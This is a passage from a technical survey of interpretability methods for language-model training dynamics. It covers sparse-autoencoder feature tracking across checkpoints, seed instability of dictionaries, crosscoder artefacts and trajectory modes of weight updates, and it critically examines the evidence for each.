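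He and colleagues combined six measures of change, including how far the decoder directions rotate, into one score. In Pythia, the score peaked between steps 512 and about 1,600, or 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training. That range includes the turn that Ge and colleagues found around step 1,000. The score also peaked within the first few percent of training in OLMo-2-7B, which has a different architecture and training recipe.

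An ability can seem to appear later than it did if the unembedding develops late. After "The keys to the cabinet", Pythia-1B at step 1,000 gives a higher probability to "is" than to "are". When He and colleagues applied the final unembedding to the same hidden state, the result was "are". The hidden state already contained the information that the subject was plural, but the unembedding at step 1,000 didn't yet use it to favour "are".

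They then trained 31-million-weight models that differed only in the learning rate of the unembedding, which was 0.25, 1 or 4 times the usual value. With a higher rate, the unembedding developed earlier and the gap between the information in the hidden states and the information in the outputs closed sooner, but the final loss hardly changed. They trained each model only once, but the experiment meets the stricter version of the intervention test because it changes the course of training.

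### Do long-lived features matter more?

*Features have life history. And we should care* examines whether a feature's history is related to its importance. It calls a feature a *persistent carrier* if the feature's chain of matches covers at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. It found 51 persistent carriers in Pythia-160M and 49 in Pythia-410M. At step 1,000, the smaller model still predicted text badly, but 73% of its carriers already existed, as did 59% of the larger model's.

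The definition of a carrier partly explains this early start. A feature that first appears at step 80,000 can cover only three checkpoints, which is too few for a carrier, so every carrier must exist by step 40,000. The paper also reports that every carrier existed by step 1,000 when carriers had to cover all six checkpoints, but that requirement guarantees the result.

To measure the carriers' importance, the paper removed all of them at once, across all layers, and recorded how much the model's loss rose. It did the same for two control groups of about the same size. One contained *roots* that didn't persist, and the other contained *leaves* that fire about as often as the carriers. In the paper's hierarchy, a root is a feature whose firings cover those of at least ten narrower features, and a leaf covers none. The table gives the rise in loss in *nats*, with 95% intervals in brackets.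 A rise of 0.9 nats means that the probability of the correct next token falls by a factor of about 2.5 on average.

| Removed features | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent carriers | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Non-persistent roots | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Leaves | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

In Pythia-160M, the intervals for the carriers and the non-persistent roots overlap between 0.51 and 0.90. The difference may still be real, since all the groups were tested on the same text, but an interval for the difference itself would be more informative. In Pythia-410M, removing the carriers clearly harms the model more than removing either control group. But removing the leaves does more harm than removing the non-persistent roots, the reverse of the order in the smaller model, so it isn't clear which group is the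 right baseline. The paper also matched the leaves to the carriers by how often they fire but doesn't describe doing so for the roots, and removing a group that fires more often could do more harm regardless of the group's history.

The carriers that Pythia-160M depends on most are also hard to interpret. Removing the 19 with unclear labels, many of which respond to stray bytes, fragments of Chinese or Japanese characters, or HTML separators, raised the loss by 0.91 nats (0.06 to 2.55). Removing the 32 with clearer labels, such as sentence openings and word endings, raised it by 0.001 (−0.31 to 0.17). These results don't support the idea that the model depends on a lasting set of recognisable linguistic features.

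### Predicting which features will last

The paper also tried to predict which features would become carriers from six of their properties at step 1,000, such as how broadly they fire. The predictor's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random future carrier above a random other feature, was 0.80 for Pythia-160M and 0.83 for Pythia-410M, well above the 0.50 expected from random guessing. But carriers are so rare that most features predicted to be carriers are not. Four of the 37 highest-ranked features in Pythia-160M were carriers, whereas random selection would find fewer than one.

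In one of its supporting checks, the paper reports an AUC of 0.76 for layer 11 of Pythia-160M, which was held out of the predictor's training. This is puzzling because the layer has no carriers, so there is nothing to rank above the other features. The layer has no carriers because its number of active features fell from 612 at step 80,000 to 39 at step 120,000, while the model's loss continued to improve. The layer's activations had become concentrated in far fewer directions, and training the final autoencoder ten times as long hardly changed the number of active features. By the end, replacing the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction was worse than replacing them with their average. Many of the features missing from the dictionary may therefore still be in the model.

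The carriers' firing patterns settled well before their decoder directions, which at step 1,000 were still almost random relative to their final values. Replacing the carriers' directions in the finished dictionaries with those from step 1,000 raised the loss by 0.96 nats in Pythia-160M and 0.61 in Pythia-410M, slightly more than removing the carriers did. The paper concludes that most of the carriers' importance comes from how their directions were adjusted later. But adding a vector that points the wrong way can be worse than adding nothing, so the rise in loss doesn't measure how much the adjustment contributed.

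A feature's decoder direction can also change without any change in what the model does with the feature. Rotating the residual stream, with matching changes to the layers around it, changes every decoder direction but leaves the firing patterns the same, so of the two, only firing patterns pass the reparameterisation test. Such a rotation would preserve the angles between features' decoder directions, so comparing those angles at two checkpoints could show how much of the drift is shared and how much is specific to individual features.

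## How much of a feature's history comes from the dictionary?

When a feature from step 10,000 has no match at step 20,000, the network may have changed, or the difference may come from the dictionaries. The second dictionary may start from different random weights (a different *seed*), and its features also depend on its size, its sparsity penalty and how much data it trains on. Matches also depend on the threshold. If it is a cosine similarity of 0.7, directions 45° apart match (their similarity is 0.71) but directions 46° apart don't.

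If a feature is perpendicular to all the others and has strength a in some activation, the autoencoder minimises (a − f)² + λf, where λf is the penalty. The best activity f is a − λ/2, or zero if a is below λ/2. A feature of strength 0.4 therefore has an activity of 0.15 when λ = 0.5 and disappears when λ = 1. Its activity can also change when λ is fixed. If the whole residual stream doubles in length during training, the rescaling step before each layer cancels the change, but the feature's strength rises to 0.8. With λ = 1, its activity goes from 0 to 0.3, and a researcher who hasn't rescaled the activations will record the birth of a feature.

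### Two dictionaries for one plane

Suppose a network represents the time on a clock with two perpendicular directions, one for the cosine of the hour hand's angle and one for its sine. The twelve hours then lie on a circle in the plane of these directions. Dictionary A has three features in this plane, pointing to 12, 4 and 8 o'clock. Dictionary B has three pointing to 2, 6 and 10. Either dictionary can reconstruct every hour exactly from one or two of its features.

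| Hour | Active features in A | Active features in B |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 o'clock (1) | 10 o'clock (1), 2 o'clock (1) |
| 1 | 12 o'clock (1.15), 4 o'clock (0.58) | 10 o'clock (0.58), 2 o'clock (1.15) |
| 2 | 12 o'clock (1), 4 o'clock (1) | 2 o'clock (1) |

Both dictionaries have the same total activity over all twelve hours, so they have the same sparsity penalty. A simple encoder can only approximate these activities, but it approximates them equally well for both dictionaries, because rotating the clock by two hours turns A into B.

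Now suppose A comes from step 10,000 and B from step 20,000, and the network hasn't changed in between. Each feature in A is 60° from the nearest features in B, which is a cosine similarity of 0.5. Matching by cosine similarity with a threshold of 0.7 therefore records three deaths and three births. Matching by firing pattern with a threshold of 0.5 also fails, because the activities of neighbouring features correlate at only 0.42 over the twelve hours.

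Comparing the planes gives the right answer. For each feature in B, we calculate how much of its squared length lies in the plane spanned by A's features. The result is 100% for all three. In a residual stream with 1,000 dimensions, the average for random directions would be 0.2%.

Dictionary size can produce a split in the same way. A dictionary with twelve features could give each hour its own, and A's 12 o'clock feature would then seem to have split into several narrower ones.

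### How many features reappear?

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how much dictionaries vary when only the seed changes. They trained 96 top-k autoencoders on activations from layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and 64 active per token. For each feature in one autoencoder, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a match, defined as a feature whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of the original feature. They called a feature *stable* if it had a match in at least 95% of the other runs and *unstable* if it had one in at most 5%. About 52% of features were stable and 10% unstable.

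The average feature reappeared in about 75% of runs. If someone had treated two of these dictionaries as coming from different checkpoints, about a quarter of the features would have seemed to disappear, even though the network hadn't changed.

The unstable features contributed much less to reconstruction and prediction. Gerasimov and colleagues removed groups of features from the reconstructed activations and ran the rest of GPT-2 on the result. Unstable features fire on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%, so they removed four unstable features for every stable one. Even so, removing the unstable features changed R-squared and the next-token loss only slightly, and removing the stable ones did far more damage. Stable features therefore account for most of the dictionary's useful content, but this test doesn't give exact shares because the effects of overlapping features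 don't add up.

Stable and unstable features also respond to different things. Among features with reasonably accurate automatic labels, the word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of labels for unstable features and 11.3% of labels for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively.

These differences suggest another explanation for some findings of the tracking studies. The studies may have found that long-lived features matter more to the model partly because autoencoders find important features reliably. Features for word fragments may look short-lived because autoencoders don't find them reliably.

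The unstable features may be like the clock features, with each run dividing the same space differently. The directions that best summarised the unstable features in one run summarised those in other runs almost as well. But this overlap is much weaker evidence than two dictionaries giving the same plane. The unstable features had an effective rank of about 59% to 65% of the layer's dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones, and a random direction would have about 60% of its squared length in a subspace the size of the unstable one.

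A test on artificial data supports the explanation more directly. Gerasimov and colleagues built 32-dimensional activations from 80 features in general directions and 20 confined to one plane. Autoencoders trained with different seeds found the 80 almost every time, but features in the plane reappeared with probability about 0.25. Sharing a plane is therefore enough to make features unstable, though they acknowledge that instability may have other causes in real models.

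Training the autoencoders for longer reduced the share of unstable features at first, but it levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens. Autoencoders with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty had almost no unstable features at a similar sparsity, but their R-squared was 0.83 instead of 0.89. The researchers avoided this trade-off by pooling features from several runs, keeping those that reappeared most often and briefly retraining the resulting dictionary. Its R-squared was close to that of an ordinary dictionary.

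### Accurate dictionaries can still disagree

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether a dictionary that rebuilds the activations well also contains the right features. They trained dictionaries on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with one trained on 500 million. They measured reconstruction by the *loss recovered*, which is 1 if the language model predicts as well from the rebuilt activations as from the originals, and 0 if it does no better than with the activations set to zero.

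For Gemma-2-2B, they used BatchTopK autoencoders, which keep the strongest activations across a whole batch instead of a fixed number for each token. At 5 million tokens, the loss recovered was already about 0.98, compared with 0.99 for the reference, but only 2.2% of features strictly matched. A strict match required a feature's encoder vector and decoder direction to be paired with the same partner, both with a cosine similarity above 0.7. The share of strict matches rose to 16.9% at 25 million tokens and 28.9% at 50 million. For Pythia-160M, which several of the tracking studies used, it rose from 1.7% at 5 million tokens to 14.9% at 50 million.

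The strict criterion makes the dictionaries look more different than they are. At 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder already gave the same partner for 66.6% of Gemma's features, although the directions were often far apart. But the runs probably started from the same random weights, since two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe have the same index in both dictionaries. Dictionaries with different seeds might agree even less.

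This seems to support SAE-Track's approach of starting each dictionary from the previous one. But SAE-Track retrains some of its dictionaries on only 5 million tokens, so a feature could survive because the retraining was too short to replace it.

### Features in an untrained network

A clear label doesn't show that a feature is real or learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, on the same models at step 0, and on versions with the trained weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance. A language model wrote a label for each feature, then used the label to judge which highlighted tokens activated the feature. In many settings, the scores for these judgments were similar for trained and random networks,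 especially in the larger models. The scores fell to nearly chance when the researchers gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred.

One possible reason is that text is sparse before any network processes it. Suppose a token's embedding is x = Dz, where z lists a few active properties and D contains their directions. A random weight matrix W turns this into Wx = (WD)z, which is still a sum of the same few properties in new directions. An autoencoder can find these properties even though the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues also found that random networks may make their inputs look sparser, and they left open which effect matters more.

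In their results, features in later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, while features in random networks mostly responded to one or a few. The label scores don't capture this difference. A feature for requests or excuses is therefore stronger evidence of learning than a feature for a single word.

Seed stability also distinguishes trained networks from untrained ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on an untrained GPT-2, the share of stable features fell sharply across a wide range of thresholds, although automatic labels could still score well. Stability is therefore a useful check on labels, but it can distort feature histories. If dictionaries become more reproducible as the network learns, matching will show more births and deaths early in training than later, even if the network changes at a constant rate. Gerasimov and colleagues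 compared only a trained network with an untrained one, so it is unknown how stability changes during training.

### How crosscoders create false births

Crosscoders don't need matching, but they have other problems. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) studies a crosscoder trained on two versions of Gemma 2 2B, a base model and a chat model fine-tuned from it. A feature whose decoder norm is near zero in the base model seems to be new in the chat model. The paper identifies two ways a penalty on decoder norms can produce this near-zero norm even when both models have the feature.

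*Complete shrinkage* is the effect calculated at the start of this section. With λ = 1, a feature that contributes 0.4 to the base model's activation and 2 to the chat model's ends up contributing 0 and 1.5. The base model's 0.4 becomes part of the reconstruction error, so the feature looks new in the chat model.

*Latent decoupling* happens because the penalty is the same for one shared feature as for two separate ones. A shared feature with an activity of 2 and a decoder norm of 1 in both models has a penalty of 2 × (1 + 1) = 4, ignoring λ. Two separate features, one for each model, have a total penalty of 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 4. If the two models were checkpoints, a feature present in both could therefore look like one feature disappearing and another forming. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, in which a base-only feature and a chat-only feature had identical directions.

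Their test, *Latent Scaling*, uses a supposedly new feature's firing pattern and its direction in the chat model. It finds the multiple of these that best fits the base model's activations, then divides it by the multiple that best fits the chat model's activations. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it. Repeating the calculation on the crosscoder's error detects shrinkage, and on its reconstruction, decoupling.

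Most of the 3,176 features that looked specific to the chat model failed this test. The problem was addressed with a BatchTopK crosscoder, which has no direct penalty on decoder norms and limits the number of active features, so one shared feature uses less of that limit than two separate ones. Most of its chat-only features passed. Minder and colleagues then took the 3,176 BatchTopK features that looked most specific to the chat model, added them to the base model's activations one half at a time, and ran the remaining layers of the chat model. The more specific half closed 50% of the gap in predictions near the start of a response, and the other half closed 6%. In the original crosscoder, decoder norms did not give a useful ranking, but Latent Scaling did.

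These experiments compared two finished models at a middle layer, so they don't show how common the artefacts are in crosscoders for pretraining. The classifier test by Ge and colleagues is somewhat reassuring about their own crosscoders, because features with low decoder norms were also harder to read from the activations. But neither BatchTopK nor Latent Scaling helps with features like "firm", which fire on different inputs as training goes on.

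### When is there only one right dictionary?

Some activations do have a unique dictionary. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, define ideal features, which they call atoms, as directions that rebuild each activation from at most K of them while remaining distinguishable. If μ is the largest overlap between any two atoms, ignoring its sign, different combinations can't be confused as long as

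μ < 1/(2K − 1)

The clock dictionaries fail this condition when overlap is measured by ordinary cosines. They use up to two features at a time, so the limit on overlap is 1/3, but their features overlap by 0.5. A dictionary with six directions, one for each pair of opposite hours, would pass if activities could be negative, because each hour would then need only one direction. The limit would be 1, and the largest overlap would be 0.87. The condition becomes very strict when many features are active together. With K = 50, the limit is about 0.01.

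Hu and colleagues adapt the measure of overlap to the network's activations and score a dictionary by how close it comes to satisfying the condition. They call this score stability, but it measures whether the features within one dictionary are distinguishable, not whether they reappear with another seed. Their other score, fidelity, is R-squared. Neurons had high fidelity and low stability, while features from existing public dictionaries were generally more stable but less faithful. Hu and colleagues prove that autoencoders with activation thresholds can identify atoms under appropriate conditions. They then test a version called BiJumpReLU, in which each feature has a positive and a negative threshold. The table gives average results for Gemma2-2B on Wikipedia text.

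| Autoencoder | Fidelity (%) | Stability (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 75.5 | 85.6 |
| Top-k | 88.7 | 39.3 |
| JumpReLU (positive thresholds only) | 94.9 | 98.4 |
| BiJumpReLU | 97.3 | 99.8 |

Top-k does worse than ReLU here, as it did in the seed experiments, even though the two papers define stability differently. This suggests that the choice of autoencoder contributes to the problem. But neither score in the table compares two training runs. If real activations meet the theorem's conditions, BiJumpReLU autoencoders with different seeds should find the same atoms, and the reappearance test could check this directly.

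Ghosh and colleagues also prove that dictionaries trained on part of the data approach the full-data dictionary as the total amount of data grows. They assume in the proof that all the best dictionaries contain the same features, which is not true of the three-feature clock dictionaries.

### Controls for a claim about feature history

The most important control is to train several dictionaries with different seeds at every checkpoint. Suppose 25% of features have no match in another dictionary from the same checkpoint, and 40% have no match in a dictionary from a neighbouring checkpoint. Only the extra 15 percentage points are evidence that the network changed. The same-checkpoint unmatched rate may fall as the network learns, so researchers need to measure it throughout training.

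Other controls deal with more specific problems:

- Rescale the activations to a common size, then repeat the analysis with other dictionary sizes, sparsity levels and matching thresholds.
- Compare the subspaces spanned by unmatched features, using random subspaces of the same dimension as a baseline.
- Apply the whole procedure to the network at step 0 and to a network with randomised weights, to see which labelled features appear without learning.
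- In a crosscoder, apply Latent Scaling to every feature that seems to appear or disappear.

A version of Ge and colleagues' classifier test can check an individual feature's disappearance without a second dictionary. The researcher trains the classifier to predict, from the later checkpoint's activations, which inputs activated the feature at the earlier one. If the classifier succeeds on new inputs where it fails on a randomised network, the later network still carries the information despite the missing feature.

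## What do the main directions of weight change reveal?

We can also study the saved weights directly, without the second model that dictionary features require. We subtract each checkpoint's weights from the next one's to get a list of *updates*, then use SVD to find the directions along which many weights moved together, called *trajectory modes*. Unlike the modes of a linear network, which come from its training data, trajectory modes come from the recorded run.

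### From checkpoints to modes

Let θₜ be the list of all the weights at checkpoint t, and let vₜ = θₜ₊₁ − θₜ be the update that follows it. For a network with P weights and T recorded updates, we stack the updates side by side in a table with P rows and T columns. SVD turns this table into perpendicular directions u₁, u₂ and so on, each a list of P numbers with length 1. The amplitude aₖ,ₜ = uₖ · vₜ is the distance that update t moves along direction k, and together the modes reproduce every update exactly:

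vₜ = a₁,ₜu₁ + a₂,ₜu₂ + …

The two-weight table in the first section has the updates (4, 2) and (2, 4). Their modes are the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both updates have an amplitude of 4.24 along the first mode, and their amplitudes along the second are 1.41 and −1.41. The directions stay fixed for the whole run, and only the amplitudes change.

There can't be more modes than updates, so 51 checkpoints give at most 50 modes, even if the network has 70 million weights. The sum above would be exact for random updates too, so its exactness isn't evidence of structure. The interesting question is whether a few modes are enough to approximate the updates well.

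### Does training use only a few directions?

In *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018) suggested that learning may happen in the small space spanned by the directions in which the loss curves most sharply. They measured this curvature with the *Hessian*, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. In a network that sorts images into ten classes, the loss curves much more sharply in about ten directions than in the rest. The share of the gradient's squared length in these directions started small and soon came close to 1. After about 100 steps, the space they spanned changed little, while the next ten directions kept turning.

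Later experiments contradicted that suggestion. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) first trained a network normally, then kept only the part of each update that lay in the sharp directions. The training loss stopped falling. When it kept only the remainder, called the *bulk*, the loss fell as in normal training. *BSFA* (2025) rescaled the two parts separately after 4,000 steps and found that the size of the bulk part strongly affected training speed, while the size of the sharp part did not. *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (2026), which works out the step sizes at which each part lowers the loss, credits the original discovery to a 2024 paper by Song and others.

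A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the loss is (100x² + y²)/2, the learning rate is 0.02, and training starts at x = 0.1 and y = 1. The initial gradient is (10, 1), so 99% of its squared length lies along x. But each step only flips the sign of x, so the x term of the loss stays at 0.5. Meanwhile y shrinks by 2% per step, and after 100 steps the y term has fallen from 0.5 to 0.009.

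If we save the weights at every step, the first trajectory mode lies almost exactly along x and accounts for 99.8% of the squared movement. If we save them at every second step, the movement along x cancels and the only remaining mode is along y. The main direction of weight change therefore depends on how often we save the weights.

*Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) uses "bulk" in a different sense. It examines how a network's final weights depend on its initial ones, and its bulk consists of directions in which training leaves a small change to the initial weights almost unaltered. Training restricted to bulk directions failed unless it used around 4,000 of them, whereas about 300 "stable" directions, in which training shrinks such changes, were enough. So a network can learn in a small subspace, but not one made up of the directions of steepest curvature.

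### Random walks also look simple

Researchers have often plotted training runs by applying principal component analysis to the positions θₜ instead of the updates. The plots tend to show smooth curves, with most of the variance in two components. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, showed that a process that learns nothing gives the same picture. They considered a random walk, in which every step is independent of the others. If there are many more dimensions than steps and the walk is long, component k accounts for a share

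6/(π²k²)

of the variance. The first three components account for 61%, 15% and 7%.

This happens because each position is the sum of all the steps so far, so positions a few steps apart are close together and positions many steps apart are far apart. For a walk of n steps, the position at step t along component k follows a cosine, cos(πkt/n). Because cos 2z = 2cos² z − 1, plotting the second component against the first gives a parabola. A smooth arc through weight space may therefore reflect only the order of the checkpoints.

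Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared this prediction with ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights. The components of its weight changes resembled those of a random walk with a steady drift added. The first component was larger than predicted, especially at the end of training, and the others matched fairly well. So the network moved in a consistent direction for long stretches, but the curves in the other components are weak evidence of anything.

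The warning also applies to *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa, 2026), which reduces each checkpoint to a single number. The numbers are chosen so that the distances between them match the distances between checkpoints as closely as possible. With Euclidean distances, this gives the first principal component of the positions, which also rises or falls smoothly for a random walk. The paper gets stronger evidence by comparing pairs of networks whose starting weights differed by at most 0.00000001. At high learning rates, the networks separated exponentially when measured across about 50,000 weights, and the single number preserved this separation.

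Stacking updates rather than positions avoids the artefact. Independent steps in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so no single direction accounts for much of the movement. In a random walk of 1,000 equally long steps, the first component of the positions accounts for 61% of the variance, while the first mode of the updates accounts for about 0.1% of the movement.

### From weight movement to output change

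Even a real trajectory mode may have little to do with what the network learns, as the movement along x shows. Honarvar (2026), in *Mode Dynamics*, therefore calculates how each mode affects the network's outputs. Let J(θₜ) be the table of how strongly each output responds to a small change in each weight at checkpoint t. Then J(θₜ)uₖ is the effect of moving one unit along mode k, and the mode's contribution to the next change in the outputs is approximately

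aₖ,ₜ J(θₜ)uₖ

The contributions of all the modes, summed over all the updates, should equal the total output change. If the contributions of a few modes add up to nearly the same change, learning is compact in these coordinates.

The effect of a mode changes during training even though its direction does not. For example, if both weights in the network y = w₂w₁x grow from 0.1 to 1, the slope rises from 0.01 to 1 and the weights move 1.27 units along their only mode, (0.71, 0.71). Movement along this mode changes the slope by 0.14 per unit at the start and 1.41 per unit at the end. Using the initial effect throughout predicts a change of 1.27 × 0.14 = 0.18, while using the average effect along the path, 0.78, gives the correct change of 0.99. The first calculation freezes J at initialisation, as does the neural tangent kernel in its simplest form.

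Public checkpoints are often thousands of steps apart, so Honarvar evaluates J at several points on the straight line between neighbouring checkpoints. Training may never have passed through these points, but with enough of them the full sum approaches the correct output change whatever route training took. The contributions of individual modes can still depend on the route.

To measure how many modes matter, Honarvar adds up each mode's contributions over time, squares the result and sums over inputs and outputs. Dividing by the total for all modes gives each mode a share ρₖ. The *participation ratio* is

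1/(ρ₁² + ρ₂² + …)

This measure works like the effective number of directions d_C, so ten equal shares give 10. The shares don't divide up the net change. If one mode raises a logit by 5 and another lowers it by 4, their shares are 61% and 39%, but the logit rises by only 1.

In 675 runs of small transformers, the average participation ratio was 3.8 for copying a visible token, 11.0 for induction and 13.0 for memorising random labels. All the networks reached perfect training accuracy, so the ratio distinguishes tasks that final accuracy does not. These figures describe only the sequences the networks trained on.

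### Good reconstructions with the wrong answers

The largest test used 51 public checkpoints of Pythia-70M, from step 0 to step 143,000, which gave 50 modes. Honarvar ranked the modes by their effect on the logits for 128 texts. The main analysis, with all settings fixed in advance, measured how well the top-ranked modes reproduced the logit changes on 128 new texts. A later comparison instead ranked the modes by how far the weights moved along them. *Top-token agreement* is the share of texts for which the reconstruction and the trained model predict the same next token.

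| Modes kept | R-squared, ranked by output effect | R-squared, ranked by weight movement | Agreement, ranked by output effect | Agreement, ranked by weight movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.451 | 0.121 | 0% | 4.7% |
| 5 | 0.728 | 0.134 | 0% | 8.6% |
| 10 | 0.858 | 0.741 | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 0.967 | 0.945 | 0% | 0% |
| 50 | 0.9998 | 0.9998 | 77.3% | 77.3% |

The modes with the most weight movement don't always change the logits most. The participation ratio was 5.1 for output effects and 16.7 for weight movement. Because the earliest intervals on this schedule are short, random updates of constant size would give a ratio of about 40 for weight movement, or less if the steps shrank during training. The measured 16.7 is therefore only modest evidence that the weights moved together.

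But with 20 modes, the reconstruction didn't rank the trained model's predicted token in its top 50 for any of the texts, even though its R-squared was 0.967. Honarvar explains that R-squared counts all 50,304 logits, while the prediction depends only on the largest.

The definition of R-squared probably contributes too. Honarvar subtracts each text's average logit change but not the average change across texts. Suppose training changes the logits of three tokens by (6, 4, −10) for one text and (4, 6, −10) for another. A reconstruction of (5, 5, −10) for both has a squared error of 4 out of a total of 304, so R-squared is 0.987, even though the reconstruction contains no information about which token suits which text. If we first subtract the average across texts, R-squared is zero. Pythia learns token frequencies early, so a reconstruction could score well by lowering the logits of rare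 tokens in every text.

The ranking by output effect is also worse by another measure, since with up to ten modes it gave probabilities further from the trained model's than the ranking by weight movement did. "Largest output effect" is therefore only meaningful if we specify how to measure the output.

Numerical error caused some of the missing agreement. Using eight points between checkpoints instead of two raised the agreement of the complete reconstruction from 77.3% to 97.7%. Dropping modes caused the rest. With 101 checkpoints and eight points per interval, a reconstruction from 80 of the 100 modes reached only 64.1% agreement.

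Two controls support the method. Freezing J at its initial value gave an R-squared of −0.018 with all 50 modes, so the changes in J matter. Shuffling the updates among the weights and randomly flipping their signs gave an R-squared of −0.890. Unlike the harmless reordering of neurons, this shuffle moves the updates without moving the weights they belong to.

### Blocking a mode during training

A reconstruction can't show that learning depends on a mode, so Honarvar also intervened in an induction task. Each context contains an anchor token followed by its target, two filler tokens, and the anchor again at the end, where the network has to predict the target. A one-layer transformer with 13,472 weights trained on 864 contexts, and another 216 were reserved for testing. After finding the modes of a finished run, Honarvar restarted from the same initial weights and removed the part of every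 gradient g that lay along the leading mode u:

g − (u · g)u

The network could then move in every direction except that one. Two controls removed other directions. The *energy-matched* control removed a mode with similar weight movement but a smaller effect on the output. The *tensor-matched* control removed a version of the leading mode whose entries and signs had been shuffled within each weight matrix or other block of weights. The table gives average accuracy on the reserved contexts over five runs.

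| Direction removed | Step 7,000 | Step 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.7% | 99.4% |
| Leading mode | 29.8% | 34.6% |
| Energy-matched mode | 89.1% | 93.2% |
| Tensor-matched direction | 95.7% | 99.5% |

Guessing among the three tokens other than the anchor would give 33%, so blocking the leading mode left the network at about chance. The energy-matched control is more informative than the shuffled one, because a shuffled direction is close to random and usually contains only a tiny part of the gradient, so removing it was unlikely to do much harm.

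The result is impressive for one direction out of 13,472, but training stopped at step 10,000, so we don't know whether the blocked networks would have reached another solution later. Blocking more modes didn't consistently lower accuracy more. At step 7,000, accuracy was 21.5% with three modes blocked and 38.6% with five.

### What a mode cannot identify

Computing the modes requires the completed run. Even the suppression experiment, which changes training, uses a direction found from a previous run with the same starting point. Honarvar leaves to future work the question of whether modes found from early checkpoints alone can be used for prediction. Each run has its own modes, and the experiments don't establish whether the same modes recur with other random starts.

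The choice of checkpoints affects individual modes more than overall compactness. In a smaller version of the induction task, saving weights every 100 steps instead of every 1,000 raised the average number of modes needed for 90% of the total output effect from 2 to 3. But the spaces spanned by the five leading modes from the two schedules overlapped by only 0.53 out of 1 on average. In Pythia, going from 51 to 101 checkpoints raised the number of modes needed for 90% from 13 to 21. A label such as "mode 3 of Pythia-70M" therefore identifies a specific mode only if the checkpoints are also listed.

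Modes also fail the reparameterisation test. Suppose a ReLU neuron's incoming weight and outgoing weight both change by 1, so that the mode is (0.71, 0.71). Rescaling the neuron by ten throughout the run turns the same update into (10, 0.1), and the mode then points almost entirely along the incoming weight. This happens because SVD treats a unit of movement in every weight as equally important, although the units are partly arbitrary.

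Each mode also has an entry for every weight in the network (70 million in Pythia-70M), so it doesn't correspond to a single component. We could measure an attention head's share of a mode by adding up the squared entries for that head's weights, but a head with a small share might still produce most of the mode's effect. If two modes have equal singular values, only the plane they span is well defined, as with the interaction basis.

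### Dividing the loss among weights

Researchers can find out which weights helped lower the loss by using a different calculation that treats each weight separately. *LCA* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2019) introduced *loss change allocation*, which multiplies each weight's movement by the slope of the loss in that weight. If two weights both rise by 0.1 and their slopes are −3 and 1, the first lowers the loss by 0.3 and the second raises it by 0.1. Researchers can add these contributions over weights and steps to get a total for a neuron or a layer. Lan and colleagues found that some entire layers raised the loss over training, and suggested that these layers oscillate out of step with the others.

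The slope at the start of a step can give a very poor estimate of how much the loss changes. In the earlier example, x moves by −0.2 where the slope is 10, which suggests that the loss falls by 2. The actual change is zero, because the curvature adds 2 back. Lan and colleagues deal with this by integrating the slope along the path between steps.

In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) extend the idea to arbitrary directions and single examples. They collect high-curvature directions at each checkpoint and estimate how much movement along each one changes the loss on each example, correcting for curvature. To exclude oscillations, they drop directions along which the average loss rises over the run. They then group examples whose losses change at similar times along the same direction.

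In a model that adds three-digit numbers, grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves recovered the position of the digit being predicted. Grouping them by direction also recovered whether the sum involved carrying. An example can need both skills, and its ordinary loss curve mixes them. So a direction in the weights can help reveal a skill even if we don't know which neurons or heads it involves. Like trajectory modes, though, these directions come from the whole run.

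### Speeds and stages

*Koopman modes* describe how quickly patterns grow, shrink or oscillate. The method looks for quantities that follow a linear rule from one step to the next, even if the weights themselves don't. In the simplest version, we record the weights at successive steps and find the matrix that best maps each state to the next. The eigenvalues of this matrix describe the motion. For gradient descent on the loss (100x² + y²)/2 with a step size of 0.02, the eigenvalues are −1 for x, which changes sign at every step, and 0.98 for y, which shrinks by 2% per step. SVD of the same updates ranks x first because x moves further, but its eigenvalue of −1 shows that it makes no progress.

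*Identifying Equivalent Training Dynamics* (2023), by Redman, Bello-Rivas and colleagues, uses these eigenvalues to compare runs. Reordering the neurons or applying a fixed rescaling between linear layers doesn't change them, so they pass tests that trajectory modes fail. The paper compares transformers that grok modular addition with ones prevented from grokking by holding their total weight size constant. Over the first 100 steps, the test losses were almost the same, but the eigenvalues differed. The grokking networks had a pair with magnitude greater than 1, which indicates unstable growth.

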